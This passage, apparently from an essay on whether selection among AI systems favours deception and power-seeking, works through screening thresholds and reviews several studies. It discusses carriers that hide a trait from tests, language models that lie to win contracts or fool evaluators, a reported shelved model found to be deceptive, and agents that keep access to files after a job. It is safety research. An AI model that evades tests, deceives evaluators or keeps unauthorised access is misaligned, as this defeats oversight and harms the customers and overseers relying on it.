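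Boudry and Friederich also doubt that highly intelligent AI systems would submit to blind evolution. Such systems would probably plan their own improvements. If so, predictions about their behaviour would depend mainly on what they wanted, as in the instrumental argument.

### How much screening is enough?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim, in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, that as a general rule any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to escape control. Antibiotics, for example, select for resistant bacteria. The rule applies to breeders as well as to feral AI. If it held without exception, domestication would be safe only if people never made a mistake in controlling reproduction.

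Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another response in PNAS, ask for something regulators could measure. They would check five things about each system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to it persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what parts of the outside world it can reach. They also want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, model merges and other parts that pass from one version to the next. They would tie each release to explicit conditions, for example that the system can't acquire cloud computing by itself and that it passes shutdown tests set in advance. They don't estimate how reliable screening has to be.

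The earlier example of 100 systems gives a simple estimate. Twenty of them are hard to replace and leave 1.5 copies each, while the other 80 leave 1. Now suppose that developers reject a fraction d of the copies that have the trait. Each carrier then leaves 1.5 × (1 − d) copies, and the trait spreads only if

1.5 × (1 − d) > 1

which means that d has to be below one third.

| Share of carriers rejected (d) | Copies left per carrier | Carriers after one generation | Carriers after ten generations |
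|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 27% | 94% |
| 10% | 1.35 | 25% | 83% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 23% | 61% |
| One third | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 16% | 1.4% |

Screening can therefore miss half of all carriers and still make the trait nearly disappear. The required rejection rate rises with the trait's advantage. If carriers leave *a* times as many copies as other systems, developers have to reject more than 1 − 1/*a* of them to make the trait rarer. That is 9% for an advantage of 1.1, 50% for an advantage of 2 and 90% for an advantage of 10.

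False alarms make it harder to keep the trait from spreading. If developers also mistakenly reject 10% of the harmless systems, they have to reject 40% of the carriers, because rejecting harmless systems leaves more room for carriers.

Retraining faulty systems has the same effect as in the earlier example, where one in ten copies lost the trait and 70% of systems ended up carrying it. If one in ten is rejected instead, the trait keeps spreading until almost every system has it. The threshold is one third in both cases, but the outcomes below it differ because a retrained system joins the harmless ones and competes with the remaining carriers, while a rejected one disappears.

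### When screening sees only part of the behaviour

These figures assume that developers miss carriers at random, so a system that is missed once is no more likely than any other to have descendants that are missed. In biology, the danger comes when descendants inherit the trait that let their ancestors escape treatment. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of periodicity in treatment coverage* notes that evidence and theory support the idea that imperfect treatments can change how harmful or transmissible a pathogen becomes.

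Suppose that 16 of the 20 carriers show the trait in tests and the other 4 show it only in situations the tests don't cover. Copies inherit this difference. Developers reject 60% of the carriers that show the trait in tests and none of the others, so they reject 48% of all carriers in the first round. That is well above one third, so the screening looks sufficient.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
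|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that show the trait in tests | 16% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| All systems that have the trait | 20% | 16% | 16% | 22% | 37% |

Test results improve in every generation, but the trait becomes slightly less common at first and then spreads. If developers had missed systems with the trait at random and rejected 48% of them each time, only about 5% of systems would have the trait after six generations.

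So the rule about imperfect control is too broad. Imperfect screening can remove a trait when its misses are random, or when it still catches more than a third of every inherited variety. Screening fails when one variety reliably escapes it and keeps its advantage. Escaping may reduce that advantage, because a coding agent that behaves well whenever tests are running may also behave well in much of its ordinary work, where the bad habit would have helped it.

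In this example, a different test that caught only 40% of the hidden carriers would make them decline. A stricter version of the original test would still miss the 4 hidden carriers and their copies. Rejecting every visible carrier would raise the hidden carriers' share after one generation to 7.0%, compared with 5.5% with no screening. Monitoring after release could serve as the different test, provided that it covers situations the earlier tests left out and that developers act on the results before customers depend on the system.

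Farmers face a related problem when pests become resistant to pesticides. According to *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, long experience in agriculture suggests that containing pests instead of trying to eradicate them can slow the spread of resistance. The article finds that containment would help in some cancer treatments and do worse than standard practice in others. Containment would be hard to recommend for AI, because it would mean leaving systems with known faults in service to keep out others with hidden faults. Unlike farmers, developers can study the faulty systems that passed a test and add the situations it missed to the next one.

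### Screening under competition

Developers screen AI systems, but customers decide which ones spread, and the two groups may favour different traits. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken screening. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer while companies and countries competed. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

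They admit that AI differs in important ways, since a general-purpose AI could fail in many more ways than a nuclear plant and engineers understand it far less well. They still see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness. Delayed detection matters more for entrenchment. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a company that slowly becomes dependent on an AI may not notice until it tries to leave, and if switching has become too expensive by then, it can't punish the fault.

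Another difficulty is that some developers may screen less strictly than others. Suppose that one developer rejects 50% of the systems that carry the trait and another rejects 10%, and that 20% of each developer's systems have the trait at first. After five generations, about 6% of the strict developer's systems have the trait, compared with 53% of the lax developer's. Whether this matters depends on the customers. If they leave the lax developer because its systems are hard to control, competition adds to the screening. If they prefer its systems because they are cheaper or finish more jobs, competition works against the screening.

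### A shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

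This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The company controlled the model's reproduction and used that control against traits that make AI harder to govern, even though delay is expensive in a competitive market. But we can't tell from one rejection what fraction of such models developers reject. To estimate d, we would also need to know how many models with similar tendencies passed.

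The decision also counts against Boudry's argument about deception. He argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone once it is in use, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. But what testers found kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. A model that had the same tendencies but concealed them better might have been in ChatGPT by October. Selection would favour the second model even if neither cared about the outcome.

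We don't know how customers would have treated the model, because it never reached them. Safety tests measure how strongly a model tends to misbehave (z in the Price equation), but not how that tendency affects the number of people who keep or copy the model (w). One could begin to estimate this effect by comparing released models of similar price and ability, and tracking whether user numbers rise or fall for those that misbehave more often.

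## What do models and experiments on selection show?

Most of the evidence about selection comes from mathematical models, simulations and small experiments. Little of it existed in 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, although economics and evolutionary biology have many. He wanted a model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to allow for contracts like those between employers and employees, in which people pay for results and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

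Researchers have since built several models of selection, in which it can spread deception or independence from people but can also favour helpfulness. The outcome depends largely on how well people tell good behaviour from bad. Experiments with language models have mostly measured deception, not power-seeking, and the language models could often have inferred on their own that deception would be useful.

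### When people reward helpful AI

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to answering Cowen. It models competing lineages of AI, each made up of many copies that share the same weights. In every generation, a copy either helps people, which uses a fraction c of its resources, or uses all its resources to make more copies. Lineages differ in how often their copies help, and new copies inherit this tendency. With probability p in each generation, a failure hits all the copies at once, and people then prefer to restore copies that have helped them.

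Helping therefore slows growth in ordinary times but saves part of the lineage after a failure. If people never misjudge a copy and the AI can't recover by itself, the fastest-growing lineage helps a fraction p/c of the time, where p is the chance of failure and c is the share of growth a copy loses by helping. If p is 2% and c is 10%, that lineage helps 20% of the time. A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. Suppose each copy leaves 1.5 copies in an ordinary generation if it doesn't help, and 1 if people restore it after a failure. A lineage that always helps then grows by about 34% per generation in the long run, compared with 41% for one that helps 20% of the time.

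The advantage of helping shrinks if the AI can recover without people. As long as people never misjudge a copy, the favoured frequency is

p/c − (1 − p) × (AI's own recovery capacity / people's capacity to restore it)

or zero if this is negative. With the same numbers, it reaches zero once the AI's own capacity is about a fifth of people's. Mistakes by people matter too. Even if the AI can't recover by itself at all, people have to judge copies correctly about 86% of the time before selection favours any helpfulness.

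Lineages can also put resources into their own recovery. Once a unit of resources protects a lineage more when used for recovery than when used to help people, selection switches abruptly from favoring helpfulness to favoring self-reliance. This is power-seeking in the minimal sense that the lineage gains control over its own survival, though nothing in the model reasons about people or wants to be independent of them.

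Cowen's optimism holds if people's rewards are large and accurate enough. When the extra reward for helping in ordinary times makes up for what an AI loses by helping then, selection favours helping all the time. But checking which AIs deserve rewards takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit from the AIs' good behaviour, so too few people may check.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. The insurance depends on copies in a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't, and this may not be true of AI. If all the copies acted alike in each generation, mixing the two behaviours would bring no benefit, and selection would normally favour always helping or never helping.

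### When evaluators can be fooled

Lo and Zhao also consider penalties for unhelpful AI. These come closest to Cowen's contracts, although the AIs in the model don't weigh up an offer. The penalties have to be strong enough to make unhelpfulness unprofitable. But if people judge imperfectly, very strong penalties favour AIs that evade control or merely appear helpful.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that design their own successors. The computing power that people give each design determines its fitness. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the first term is the variance of fitness divided by its average. This can't be negative, so average fitness never falls as long as copies are faithful. But a redesigned successor can be very different from its parent, so the second term can be large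 and negative, and fitness may even decline towards zero.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if, in addition, fitness has an upper limit and every design has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it. Whether people should welcome this depends on what they reward. If capability and fooling evaluators both add to fitness, selection favours both. For example, a design that scores 8 for capability and gains 3 by deception beats an honest design that scores 10.

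Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove some opportunities for AI to gain power by pleasing an evaluator, but the models that learned to cheat on coding tests show that AI can also exploit automatic scoring.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines how much it would help to improve alignment tests. In this simulation, a model is a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which is how good its effects on the world are, and a signal, which is how well it scores on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if it is harmful but scores well. Models with higher test scores leave more copies, which inherit their beliefs. In some versions, random changes replace a few of the inherited beliefs.

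In the simplest version, a quarter of possible beliefs are deceptive. If the signal has no connection with true value, deceptive beliefs make up about 35% of the final population on average. If the two match perfectly, none remain. Making reproduction depend more heavily on scores from a flawed test hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were classed as deceptive. Comparing these figures exaggerates the growth, because the 32% includes every harmful belief that scores well, whichever cluster it came from.

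Eicher then compared several remedies. Improving evaluators' ability to recognise true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores also fell. Adapting tests to target common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, lowered the population's true value. Combining better evaluators, adaptive tests and random changes in beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without a significant fall in test scores. Eicher regards lower scores as an economic cost, but lower scores on a more accurate test may reflect true value more closely.

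Both Harris and Eicher show how selection can favour AIs that deceive their evaluators, even if no AI decides to do so. Neither shows that selection favours power-seeking, since a deceptive system in these models doesn't need to try to control anything.

### Language models in competition

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested selection on real language models. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most readers preferred and discarded the other. This is selection within training because the messages varied, the readers' preferences determined which ones were used for training, and the model's weights retained the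 effect.

Another version of the training also taught the models to predict readers' comments. It had these effects on the share of messages with false or misleading content:

| Model and type of message | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% |
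| Llama, campaign statements | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media posts | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged harmful behaviour more often, although they were instructed to stay truthful. The trained models became somewhat more persuasive. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

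The effect is real but smaller than the headline figures suggest. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the tables these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. Still, the experiment shows that selecting for approval can make a model less truthful even when falsehood itself isn't rewarded.

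*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports much more lying, but its experiment involves little selection. Language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, with GPT-4o as the client. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would need 21 days and the other would charge at least $6,500, so both have an incentive to lie. A separate copy of GPT-4o compared the bidders' claims with the facts.

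Six models acted as bidders. Even without permission to deceive, each made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-round bids. One bidder in each pair then reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of turns with a false claim rose from 52% to 68%.

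Ying and colleagues also compared three kinds of guidance, using ten scenarios and three of the models. Neutral guidance asked an agent why it had won or lost and how to do better. Honesty guidance told it not to lie because exposure would ruin its reputation, and deception guidance told it to win at all costs. Strategies developed under deception guidance transferred best to new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract there with these strategies, while Qwen won only 67% with those developed under honesty guidance.

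Ying and colleagues conclude from this that deception generalizes better than honesty. But their "honest" agents often made false claims. Under honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi did so in about 40% of their turns, and they made more separate false claims per session than under neutral guidance. The base instructions in these runs permitted deception. The client also could not discover after signing that a bidder was unable to deliver, so lying had no later consequences.

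They call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rivals cannot displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no agent left more copies than another. Instead, each agent rewrote its own instructions after a single contest, and its next version used them. Under neutral guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of its turns, which looks much more like instrumental reasoning than selection.

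The same problem affects an experiment on aggression. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents in a simulated world where they could gather food, trade or attack each other. In one 60-turn run under survival pressure, where agents died if their food ran out, they made 76 attacks and only three survived. In a 40-turn run with mate choice, half the agents could offer to reproduce and the other half accepted or refused. Getting enough food to survive was also easier relative to reproducing in this run, and the agents made no attacks.

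This is only weak evidence that the kind of selection determines how aggressive agents become, which would support the argument from domestication. Selection had almost no chance to change behaviour in the mate-choice experiment, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet made every agent's decisions. Only three offspring were born, and they inherited attributes such as strength and charisma, but not a strategy. Claude may have avoided attacks because it saw that they wouldn't help an agent reproduce, or because stories about courtship seldom involve indiscriminate attacks. The result also comes from a single run, with a smaller grid and extra actions such as sending messages.

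### Selection without reasoning

Tierra, the simulated ecosystem mentioned earlier, avoids this problem because its programs couldn't reason. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray started with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Its descendants shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and random errors made them vary. Ray set no target for them to evolve towards, because he thought a fitness function chosen in advance would limit what could appear.

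In Tierra, parasites arose from very small errors. A program finds its own end by looking for a marker, and Ray's page *parasites* explains how changing one bit of instruction 42 creates a false marker. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. The shorter offspring lacks the code for copying, but it can reproduce by running a neighbour's code.

Some hosts then evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their code, these "hyper-parasites" captured its processor and used it to copy themselves, as *hyper-parasites* describes. Other hosts became immune, but *immunity* reports that parasites usually returned after a while by overcoming the new defence. Capturing another program's processor is power-seeking in the minimal sense, so Tierra shows that selection can produce power-seeking without goals or reasoning about what would be useful.

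Tierra doesn't show that selection usually increases a system's abilities or its control over others. Its smallest program had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the 80-instruction ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Processor time led directly to more copies, and nobody removed programs for taking it from others. By contrast, a company that finds an AI agent using a customer's computers without permission can delete the agent and refuse to copy it.

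### A test that could separate the two

None of these studies shows selection producing power-seeking in a language model independently of the model's reasoning:

| Study | Does success decide which behaviour is passed on? | Could the system reason that the behaviour pays? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | Yes | No | Helpfulness and self-reliance |
| Harris | Yes | Not in the model | Deceiving evaluators |
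| Eicher | Yes | No | Deceptive beliefs |
| El and Zou | Yes, through training | Yes | Misleading messages |
| Ying and colleagues | No, agents rewrite their own instructions | Yes | False claims |
| Pasichnyk | No, one model makes all decisions | Yes | Attacks |
| Ray | Yes | No | Exploiting other programs |

El and Zou's experiments come closest to showing that selection can favor deception as a means to an end. One trained model stated that a phone or watch accessory was made of silicone when the description mentioned no such material, and another post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78. Adding two deaths would hardly help win readers over, so training may only have strengthened a habit of giving vivid details. But El and Zou also trained the models on the reasoning that came before each winning message. If a model had reasoned that exaggeration would please readers, training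 could have strengthened that reasoning too.

An experiment could separate the effects of selection from those of reasoning by varying the rule for which agents get copied independently of what the agents know about that rule. It might start with 200 agents based on one small language model, with slight differences in their weights. Some would tend to keep access to a customer's files after finishing a job, which is a mild form of power-seeking. After each round of jobs, the experimenters would copy some agents and discard others. Copies would inherit only weights, not written notes, because notes could pass on the argument that keeping access is useful. Small random changes to the weights would add new variation.

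The agents would never see which of them the experimenters copied. Some groups would hear nothing about copying, while others would hear that agents that keep access leave more copies, whether or not this was true. If both selection and reasoning affect behaviour, the results should look like this:

| What really happens | Agents hear nothing | Agents hear that keeping access earns copies |
|---|---|---|
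| Keeping access earns more copies | Gradual rise | Immediate jump, then further rise |
| Copying is random | No steady change | Immediate jump |
| Keeping access earns fewer copies | Gradual fall | Immediate jump, then gradual fall |

Agents that are told nothing may still guess that keeping access is useful. But their guesses should be the same on average whether copying is random or favours keeping access, so a lasting difference between those groups would come from selection. The false message in the bottom row provides another check, because it makes reasoning and selection push behaviour in opposite directions. Neither comparison relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced them.

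The Price equation gives the expected size of selection's effect. With the earlier example's numbers, selection alone would raise the share of agents that keep access from 20% to 27.3% in one generation. If the share rose to 45% instead, the other 17.7 percentage points would need another explanation, such as agents working out that keeping access is useful to them. Chance would also move a 20% share, typically by about 3 percentage points in a generation with 200 agents and random copying, so the experimenters would need to repeat each condition with many separate populations.

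Selection might also favour agents that reason well about how to get copied. To test this, the experimenters could wait 20 generations, then tell both the original agents and their descendants that keeping access now reduces the number of copies. An agent that kept access out of habit would continue, while one that kept it in order to be copied would stop. If the descendants changed their behaviour more than the original agents did, selection would have made instrumental reasoning more common or more effective.

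Even a clear result would depend on the copying rule the experimenters chose. A later version could test whether real users favour power-seeking by letting companies decide which agents to keep using, and copying those. Some companies might prefer an agent that already had their files because it could start the next job sooner. Others might drop it as soon as they noticed it still had access to them.
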